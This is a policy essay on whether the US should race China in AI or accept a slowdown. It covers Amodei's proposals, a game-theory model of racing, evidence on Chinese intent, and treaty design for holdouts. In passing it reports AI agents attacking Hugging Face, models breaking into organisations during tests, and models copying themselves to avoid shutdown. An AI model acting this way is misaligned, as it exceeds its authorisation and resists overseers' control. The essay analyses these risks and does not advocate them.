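It is a question of fact how close rivals are and whether they would continue during a pause. Analysts can measure closeness, and they put the best Chinese developers four to eight months behind in mid-2026. Nobody can be certain what rivals would do during a pause without trying one. Whether a rival's victory would be worse is mainly a value judgement, although it also depends on what the rival would do with the technology. The claim about speed mixes fact and value, because it depends on how dangerous fast development is and on whether an uncontrolled AI is worse than one controlled by a rival.

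A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that view. Suppose a country that races has a 20 per cent chance of causing or suffering an AI disaster, and a 10 per cent chance of seeing a rival build powerful AI safely before it does. If it slows down, the chance of disaster falls to 10 per cent, but the chance of a rival's victory rises to 40 per cent. Racing therefore makes a rival's victory 30 points less likely and a disaster 10 points more likely, so it is the better choice only for someone who thinks a rival's victory is more than a third as bad as a disaster. People who accept all these probabilities could still disagree about whether to race.

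A Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States by changing only whose victory would be worse. A top Chinese security official came close in a September 2026 essay, accusing "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### The American versions

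President Trump gives the shortest version of the argument. On 14 September he said that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The same day, he described calls for his administration to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead. The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reported that he has also called the fear of AI taking over the world a "hoax". If that fear were baseless, speed would add little risk and the fourth premise would need no further defence.

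Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent makes a similar argument but leaves more room for safety. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*. A month earlier, he had called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it had made Beijing interested in discussing guardrails, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. House Speaker Mike Johnson has also rejected a moratorium.

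Anthropic has defended the premises at greater length in *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026 that describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, and China doesn't get comparable abilities until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese developers are only a few months behind, and their government puts AI to use faster than democracies do.

Anthropic argues that a Chinese victory would be worse mostly because of repression and war. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and enforce orders, and AI could remove that limit on their power. Armies could also field a new AI capability within weeks. The company's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used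 it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

Anthropic claims that a close race is itself a safety risk, because companies that see a rival close behind release models sooner and test them less, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It therefore wants the US government to widen the American lead by tightening chip controls, stopping distillation and promoting American AI abroad. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when that lead is large.

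This argument has a gap, because a lead gives companies time to be cautious but doesn't ensure that they will be. A company with an 18-month lead could test its models for longer, or it could use the time to get further ahead. The May paper calls for the lead without saying how much of it American companies should give up.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries, while gradually admitting any country willing to meet its standards. At home he wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, but he did not yet ask developers to slow down.

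He did so three months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for the change: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
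- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and take the problem of checking compliance seriously.

Amodei also argues in the essay that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party allows. Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises this argument in *The Race to What?*. Amodei expected those projects to run the risks that American companies were working to prevent. Even if they avoided disaster, he thought, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

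Amodei therefore combined the slowdown with a plan to hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his support for export controls and action against smuggling, foreign rentals and unauthorised distillation. He argued that a wider lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate. They could start with a ban on AI help for biological weapons and tests before release, and perhaps later agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. He thought a full global pause was unlikely because compliance would be so hard to check.

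In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Trump and Amodei both want to stay ahead of China, but Amodei wants to use some of the lead for safety. They also disagree about how to protect that lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, whereas Amodei urged policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips and wanted a lead "as large as possible".

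### A model of the race

In *Racing to the precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman turned the trade between safety and speed into a simple game. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1.
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution costs speed.
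- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − e. The number e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth slightly less than s − Δ to the follower, because that is the probability that its AI would be safe. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to cut its safety to win as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e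 is more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

| Leader's advantage Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety s | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

The first three rows support Anthropic's claim about close races. A leader with a small advantage takes few precautions, and one with no advantage takes none. The last two rows support its critics, because the same lead becomes much safer when the teams care less about who wins. Only the ratio of lead to enmity matters, so halving the enmity reduces the danger as much as doubling the lead. A policy that doubled both the American lead and each side's dread of the other's victory would leave the danger unchanged.

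Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase risk. If no team knows its own or any other team's capability, and both enmity and the maximum capability equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2 and three teams each choose 1/3, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. This is a reason to count every serious developer, including American ones, not just the best company in each country.

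The most surprising result is that knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. In the same two-team game, when both teams know their own and each other's capabilities, the average lead is 1/3 and the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when they know neither. Teams that know they are close also know how much safety they must give up to win. This doesn't show that inspections under an international limit are harmful, because the teams in the model have no agreement to keep and can use their knowledge only to race.

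The game also has a single round and a single winner, whereas Anthropic itself warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. If the contest goes on indefinitely, being a few months behind will often matter less than it does in the game. A follower in the game also cannot learn from the leader, although Chinese developers have done so for years.

### How much time does a lead buy?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants an international halt to frontier development, guesses that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. This treats the lead as a limited amount of time that the leader can use to work on safety.

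The leader can use its lead to stop completely or to slow down for longer. If it is L months ahead and slows to a fraction r of its normal speed, a rival that keeps its own pace catches up after L/(1 − r) months. A six-month lead therefore allows a complete stop for six months or half speed for twelve. At half speed, the leader makes six months of ordinary progress during that year, so either way it gains only six months of extra time for safety work.

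Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide "an extra year or two". By his own rule, the United States' lead was too short to allow that much delay, which is why he and Anthropic attach so much importance to widening it. The timing is a problem, because he feared a dangerous swarm of agents within a year but spoke of taking three to five years to widen the lead. The American government has limited means to widen it faster. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that Beijing could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which are used in missiles and drones, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components.

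The simple sum assumes that the rival's speed does not depend on the leader. A follower that learns from the leader would slow down once it had nothing left to copy. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind and could advance at only half its usual speed on its own. If American companies stopped, it could still study the models they had already sold, so it might catch up in six months. Getting six months' worth of progress ahead of them would then take another year, for a total of 18 months instead of the 12 it would take at its usual speed. The one-half is a guess, but any loss of speed would lengthen the process.

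The leader could extend its lead further by keeping its strongest models off the market so that the follower couldn't train on their outputs, but it would lose revenue. This would not help if the leader had already released the models' weights.

Self-improving AI could shorten the time a leader can safely pause. Anthropic expects better models to help their makers build the next ones, so that an advantage in compute grows into a lasting lead. If that is right, a rival that passed a paused leader might speed up and become hard to catch. A leader that believed this would not want to use up the last few months of its lead by pausing, because a mistake would have such serious consequences.

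These calculations all assume that a country's companies slow down together. An American company that slowed down alone would first lose its lead over other American companies, which may be only weeks. If China slowed down too, the United States would not have to give up any of its lead. An international limit would therefore benefit the leading country much more than pausing alone, provided that each side believed the other was complying.

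### How Beijing replied in September 2026

Amodei published his September essay on a Saturday, and Chinese officials and state media had responded by Monday. Foreign reports often merged these into a single response from "China".

The foreign ministry's reply was the mildest. On 14 September its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to a question about the essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. In the remarks WYSO reported, he objected to how Amodei described China but did not address the idea of a slower pace.

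It is less clear whether the commerce ministry was responding to Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony in AI. WYSO reports that the ministry was answering American security agencies, which had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation a few days earlier. The ministry called those claims groundless, said that many AI companies used distillation, and accused the United States of wanting a monopoly. The two reports may describe different remarks.

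The *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, made the accusation of containment most directly. Its editorial on 13 September called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said that Amodei's real aim was to curb Chinese AI and shut China out of global governance. It also said that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely. Such an editorial is evidence of what Beijing allows or wants people to read, but not a statement of government policy.

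The newspaper also interviewed three Chinese specialists, whom Stan quotes. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation but wanted to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that a company that describes AI as decisive for national security becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

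The charge that Amodei wants to contain China is partly fair. He openly asked Washington to withhold chips from China and keep the largest lead it could. But he also asked American companies to slow down and submit to outside evaluators, which would make little sense if containing China were his only goal. Xiang's criticism is more useful to anyone designing a limit. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American non-profit, raised the same problem when speaking to WYSO, asking what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to compute.

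### Objections to the race argument

**The security dilemma** arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, leaving both worse off. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if China believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A large lead might therefore provoke the conflict it was meant to deter, and governments might also turn to sabotage.

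Anthropic replies that an overwhelming lead would deter aggression and give Washington leverage to win cooperation. Bessent similarly claimed that the lead had brought Beijing to negotiate, and the two governments did agree on an incident channel while the United States was ahead. But China had proposed international discussion of AI safety years earlier, so the lead may have had little to do with the agreement. This history also covers a lead of only months, so it doesn't show how Beijing would react to a two-year lead that was still growing.

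Another objection is that **rivalry can be self-fulfilling**. In June, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci argues that China is unlikely to negotiate with people who call it a grave danger. He cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, though he acknowledges that it did not study political leaders. In the precipice model, such language raises enmity.

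Supporters of the race argument can answer that they did not create the competition. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Trump and Xi also reached their agreement on incidents within two weeks of the exchange over Amodei's essay, despite the harsh words. Hostile language probably makes a deal harder to sell to voters, but not impossible. How far China is actually racing is a separate question, and the first premise depends on it.

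Critics also ask **what it would mean to win**. Bauschard points out that one country could have the best model while the other had more AI in its factories, and that drones need minerals, energy and production lines as well as software. Anthropic partly agrees. It considers the models' intelligence the most important part of the competition, but it also counts adoption at home, sales abroad and political stability, and it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely. This weakens the premise that what matters is how close the countries' best models are. If China could gain the military or economic advantage with models several months old, keeping the best model would protect the United States less than the race argument assumes.

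American AI companies have a commercial interest in the argument for racing, which is a reason to check it carefully. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how they have invoked China to oppose regulation since 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave the United States behind. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". Samm Sacks, a China specialist, told Transformer that the tactic was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

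Anthropic has interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Export controls hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and some investors suspect that safety rules would protect the largest companies from smaller ones. But an interested party can be right, and the companies' interests conflict, since Nvidia would gain from selling chips to China and Anthropic would gain from a ban. Measurements of the gap come largely from institutes and researchers who sell no models, so readers can judge that premise without trusting any company. The claim that racing reduces risk relies much more on the companies' own accounts of how careful they are.

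That claim is hardest to defend when the danger is an uncontrolled system, which would threaten everyone no matter who built it. Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, reaches the opposite conclusion to Trump's. He told The Indian Express that the world needs an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on frontier development.

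Amodei's answer is consistent, because both dangers can be real and he thinks careful developers are less likely to lose control. In support, Anthropic notes that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety tests. If Chinese developers are less careful, which country wins would affect the chance of disaster as well as who benefits if there isn't one. But the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's own models broke into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Although American companies may well be more careful on average, the incidents of 2026 make it hard to argue that they are careful enough for racing ahead to reduce the danger. A mutual slowdown would lower the risk from both countries' developers.

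## Is China racing towards the same goal?

The race argument depends on the claim that China would press on towards human-level or superhuman AI whatever anyone else did. Whether China is trying to get there first is a separate question from whether it would carry on if the United States stopped, and people often confuse the two when they defend this claim by pointing to the strong models that Chinese companies build. A country with no interest in a race might still carry on, because its companies would keep improving the products they sell.

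Human-level AI, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. China's companies, leaders and ministries talk about AGI and superintelligence quite differently from one another, and the companies are the most ambitious.

### The companies

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in a four-hour meeting that AGI came before profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. He made the point repeatedly, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The terms of DeepSeek's June funding round suggest that this was more than a fundraising pitch. Most investors had to accept a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), and Liang put in about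 20 billion yuan himself. The only outside investor with voting rights was a state-backed AI fund.

In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025). In January 2026, senior figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing, as ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reported. But interest in AGI is not universal. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes a Chinese website that lists one quotation from each of 26 AI leaders, only two of which are about AGI.

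Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that AGI meant AI "smart enough to do human work", and that it was one long-term goal among several. Graylin and colleagues contrasted this with the idea of a conscious or godlike machine. But OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by the work it can do, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so Chinese and American companies differ less than the contrast suggests. A limit on such systems would restrict companies in both countries.

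Chinese developers released 16 models in a single month, around the time American executives were urging restraint. A DeepSeek engineer rejected the idea of slowing down, saying he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, NDTV Profit reported. But the releases are weak evidence of how Chinese companies would respond to a real limit, because developers must have started work on most of these models before Amodei published his September essay, and nobody had offered them anything in return for waiting. American companies did not stop either. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

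Chinese companies also have much less to spend. DeepSeek's two funding rounds in 2026 came to roughly $20 billion. Just one of the computing deals that Global Times lists would cost Anthropic that much in 16 months, at about $1.25 billion a month. China has less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power. But none of this shows that Chinese companies don't want to race, because a company that wants to race but can't afford to may spend no more than one that doesn't want to. Liang called computing power DeepSeek's biggest constraint and said the gap with the United States was mainly in resources, not know-how.

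### The leadership

The leadership's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan, is about using the technology. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued it in August 2025. *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, a post on Cowhig's translation blog (2026), describes it as an umbrella strategy for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and everyday life. The plan's targets for 2027 and 2030 measure how widely people use smart devices and AI agents, not how capable the best model is. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in the plan. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but commits China only to "explore development paths" towards it.

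Xi Jinping has also talked about AI as a competition. In April 2025 he urged the Communist Party's Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", in Jamestown's translation. But a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi’s Message to the Politburo on AI* concluded from the same meeting that the government was trying to improve access to computing power and data across the country, instead of putting key resources behind a few chosen AGI champions.

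In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for AI to be kept under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina's forum on the speech that it contained his first known reference to the risk of losing control of AI specifically. In January he had raised the same worry about future technologies in general. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted that safety used to come near the end of leaders' remarks on AI and was now much more prominent.

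But "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including the Party's political control and a preference for domestic technology. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026) describes China's pursuit of AI as inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. A party with that priority has good reason to fear a system nobody can control. This gives Xi a motive to support some kind of limit, but he has not said he would stop short of building such a system. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China picked out the speech's calls for new laws, risk monitoring and emergency plans, none of which requires slower progress.

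### The ministries, the provinces and the army

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article on AI the day after Amodei's September essay. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI the main arena of global technological competition and wants China to use its ability to mobilise resources nationwide. In the same passage, he asks for "an application-oriented approach" with security as the baseline.

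Accounts of Chen's article differ on whether he was responding to the Americans' slowdown proposal. The Insider, a Russian news site relaying the Washington Post, wrote that he directly linked the proposal to American export controls. The Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), says he did not mention the proposal. Bloomberg is more likely to be right, because the passage The Insider quotes is only about countries that restrict others' access to technology. According to Bloomberg, Chen worried mainly about hostile states using AI for propaganda, spying and cyber attacks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) emphasises his call for a system to prevent and control such risks. He evidently sees AI as a contest between states, but a much broader one than a race to AGI.

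The economic ministries treat AI as a general-purpose technology. Transformer reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, has compared it to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The science and education ministries are closer to the AGI project and back the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020. Its director, Zhu Songchun, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, because he thinks a general intelligence must be able to act in the physical world. Hannas, Chang and Chou found in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China's top state-funded AI institutes were exploring such alternative routes to AGI, while large models still took a significant share of investment.

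Provinces and cities also have programmes with AGI in their names. In 2023 the city of Beijing announced measures to pool computing power and explore "new paths toward AGI", and Anhui province adopted a three-year plan. But the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which could also describe an ordinary chatbot. Inner Mongolia held a general-purpose AI competition for applications, which drew more than 120 companies. Graylin and colleagues report that superiors judge local leaders on jobs, tax revenue, innovation and social stability, so many of these programmes are probably industrial policy labelled with a popular term.

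The armed forces want AI too. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the military had adapted one of Meta's older Llama models to process intelligence. Such uses don't require AGI, but they give the military a reason to oppose any limit that it expects the Pentagon to evade.

### Warnings from Chinese scientists

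Some of China's most senior scientists have warned for years about losing control of AI. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, co-wrote a 2024 paper in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warning that people could irreversibly lose control of advanced AI. Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing that March agreed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

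In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open models, given suitable tools and told to replicate, had made working copies of themselves. Meta's model succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. The researchers also reported that the models could use copying to avoid being shut down. The tests did not show that either model would replicate without being told to. China's cybersecurity standards committee has since included self-improving AI in its warnings.

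These scientists provide some support in China for a limit, but Graylin and colleagues found that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. American policy can also make the scientists' position harder. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai noted that the White House had just opened its AI plan by declaring a race for global dominance, and said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

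### Fiction, disguise or delay?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University argued in a 2025 paper that the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as "a fiction" and largely remains one. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he wrote that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the strongest versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and that there was no sign of major investment in a Chinese version of the Manhattan Project.

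Others have reached similar conclusions. Gwern wrote in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, did not think a race had begun. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) repeated the point in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, where they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which suggests that it has not raced consistently either.

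Several of these works share authors or cite one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The Transformer article, for example, draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

Jamestown reads the same documents differently. It argues that AGI has been a research goal since the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which included theory for "general" AI models, and that Beijing treats wide use and frontier research as two parts of one strategy. On this reading, the race towards AGI is disguised, because a plan can promote AGI without naming it. Jamestown is right that data centres, data and large models built for industry would also be useful for AGI. But its argument is hard to disprove, because it counts almost any support for AI as support for AGI.

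A race could also begin later. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories will follow closely if American ones achieve superintelligence. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), produced with the think tank RAND, forecasts that the race will intensify as AGI gets closer. One reason, according to a second Lowy Institute essay, is that both governments may know the technology is unsafe and still fear the other side getting it first.

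The evidence best fits a delayed contest. China's leading companies want AGI but lack the chips to pursue it at American scale, while the country's political leaders want the economic benefits of AI and have not made AGI a national priority. The case for calling the race a fiction has weakened since 2025, because AGI has appeared in the five-year plan and a state fund has bought voting shares in DeepSeek.

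The evidence therefore only partly supports the premise that China would carry on regardless. Its companies would probably continue for as long as the government let them. It is not known whether the government would let them, but it would have less reason to refuse a limit than if it were already racing.

### What would settle the question

Public documents aren't enough to establish whether China is racing towards the same goal, because a government racing in secret might also publish plans for AI in factories and hospitals, if only to avoid provoking tighter chip controls. Suppose a racing government had a 60 per cent chance of publishing such plans and a government that was not racing had a 90 per cent chance. Someone who initially thought both equally likely would, after reading the plans, think it 60 per cent likely that China was not racing. Evidence that takes substantial resources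 to produce or is hard to hide would be more informative.

One such sign would be a state-run training project, which would need tens of thousands of chips, a great deal of electricity and many well-known researchers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends watching data centres' power use, chip smuggling, and the most important companies and scientists. If a racing government had a 50 per cent chance of being caught with such a project, and a government that wasn't racing had a 5 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm, a detection would raise the probability of a race from 50 to 91 per cent. Finding nothing would lower it only to 34 per cent. Transformer reported no concerted move by the Chinese government to centralise computing power.

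False alarms are dangerous because leaders who wrongly believe they are in a close race may take risks they would otherwise avoid. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and one official later decided the claim was a sales pitch.

Secrecy around the best models would be another sign, but a more ambiguous one. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Heads of laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they had felt no pressure to close their models. The visitors suggested that the laboratories had not been told, that officials disagreed among themselves, or that the planned limits were narrow. Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI the same month. If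 Beijing did restrict its models, it might be doing so to protect trade secrets or keep dangerous tools from criminals.

The clearest sign that China is racing towards the same goal would be a decision to move scarce chips to one laboratory. Factories, hospitals and shopping sites can't use chips that are tied up in a single giant training run, so officials would be sacrificing part of AI Plus. In 2026 they did nearly the opposite, letting the rival companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent buy American H200 chips.

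### What Beijing might accept

If China is not racing towards the same goal, Beijing would give up little by accepting a cap on frontier training that left ordinary commercial AI alone. But it would also see little urgency and expect something in return. The Chinese contacts of Graylin and colleagues most often asked Washington to take companies off its sanctions and export-control lists. They also wanted access to TSMC's factories. Several supported an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, but they doubted that the United States would keep its promises. Graylin expects Beijing to be more receptive to proposals about criminals and terrorists than to ones about loss of control, so it could be hard to persuade Beijing to accept a cap justified only by loss of control.

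**If the contest is disguised**, Beijing would look for terms that helped it catch up. A single ceiling at today's frontier would stop American companies at once but leave Chinese ones room to close the gap. Beijing would probably accept that more readily than a freeze at each country's current level, which would make the American lead permanent. It might also willingly cap the computing power used to train language models if it expected to reach AGI by another route, such as Zhu's.

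**If the contest is only delayed**, the timing of a limit matters more. Beijing would give up least by accepting one while its companies lack the chips to pass the frontier, and it would give up more as Chinese chips improve. Rendall and colleagues warn that American talk of a race could push China into one, which would make a limit harder for Beijing to accept sooner. Beijing would probably want chip controls relaxed as part of a deal, but the chips it gained would also help Chinese companies race if the deal collapsed. Washington would therefore have reason to relax the controls in stages, while Beijing would want some relief up front.

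## Could a limit hold if capable states stayed out?

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state accepts them in writing. If China and 150 other countries banned large training runs and the United States did not sign, an American company could lawfully train a model of any size.

International law has two ways to bind states that haven't joined a treaty, but neither would reach the states that matter most. A practice that nearly all states follow as a legal duty can become customary law, but this usually takes many years, and a state that objects from the start is exempt. The UN Security Council can also impose measures on any UN member. In 2006 it sanctioned North Korea for testing a nuclear weapon, although North Korea had announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty that barred it from having one. But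 the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto such a decision. The Council could therefore impose a limit on India or the UAE, but not on the United States or China, the two countries closest to the frontier.

### Is a holdout a free rider?

A free rider enjoys the benefits of an agreement without sharing its costs. Suppose that accepting a limit costs a state 3 units of income and gives each of ten states, including itself, added safety worth 1 unit. If all ten accept, each gains 10 and pays 3, for a net gain of 7. A state that stays out while the other nine accept gains 9 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, each state does better by staying out, so without some further incentive no state joins and the gains are lost.

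Climate agreements are prone to free riding because each country's cuts help everyone a little. A limit on dangerous AI differs because one holdout could undo the restraint of all the others by building a system that nobody could control, but it would suffer from the disaster too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states would prefer to hold back together but keep racing because each fears that the others will. If this is right and leaders act rationally, the paper argues, a treaty would be unlikely to need enforcement. Evidence that members were complying would matter more than penalties.

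Whether leaders see it this way depends on how dangerous they think AI is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models the decision to join as a game. In a simplified version, a state values the agreement at 1, a safe victory at some higher number, and a defeat or a disaster at 0. If the leading state has an 80 per cent chance of winning the race and sees a 10 per cent risk of disaster, staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 times the value of a safe victory, so it joins only if it values that victory at less than about 1.4. If it sees a 40 per cent risk, the threshold rises to about 2.1.

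The state with the most reason to stay out is therefore a leader that expects to win and doubts the danger. In late 2026 this described the United States better than China, since President Trump had called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. The same paper suggests that a trailing state could offer the leader concessions to join. Americans usually assume the opposite situation, in which Washington must persuade a reluctant Beijing.

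### What earlier treaties did about non-parties

A treaty can guard against free riders with a clause that stops it from taking effect until certain states have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 listed states with nuclear technology have ratified it. Eight never have, including the United States, China and India, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. It may have discouraged testing anyway, since only North Korea openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025.

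To take effect, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) needed ratification by only three named states (the US, the UK and the Soviet Union) and 40 others. It took effect in 1970, and France and China joined in 1992. An AI limit would need a similarly short list of states that must ratify it first. The limit would achieve little without the US or China, so it makes sense to wait for both. But if the list also included Russia, the Russian government could block a limit that might have worked for years without Russia.

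The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to encourage states to join. Parties had to stop importing these chemicals from non-parties and, later, exporting to them. They also restricted trade in products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party that proved it was meeting the limits could be exempted from the ban. By 2009 every UN member had joined, and the parties have since eliminated about 99 per cent of the chemicals covered.

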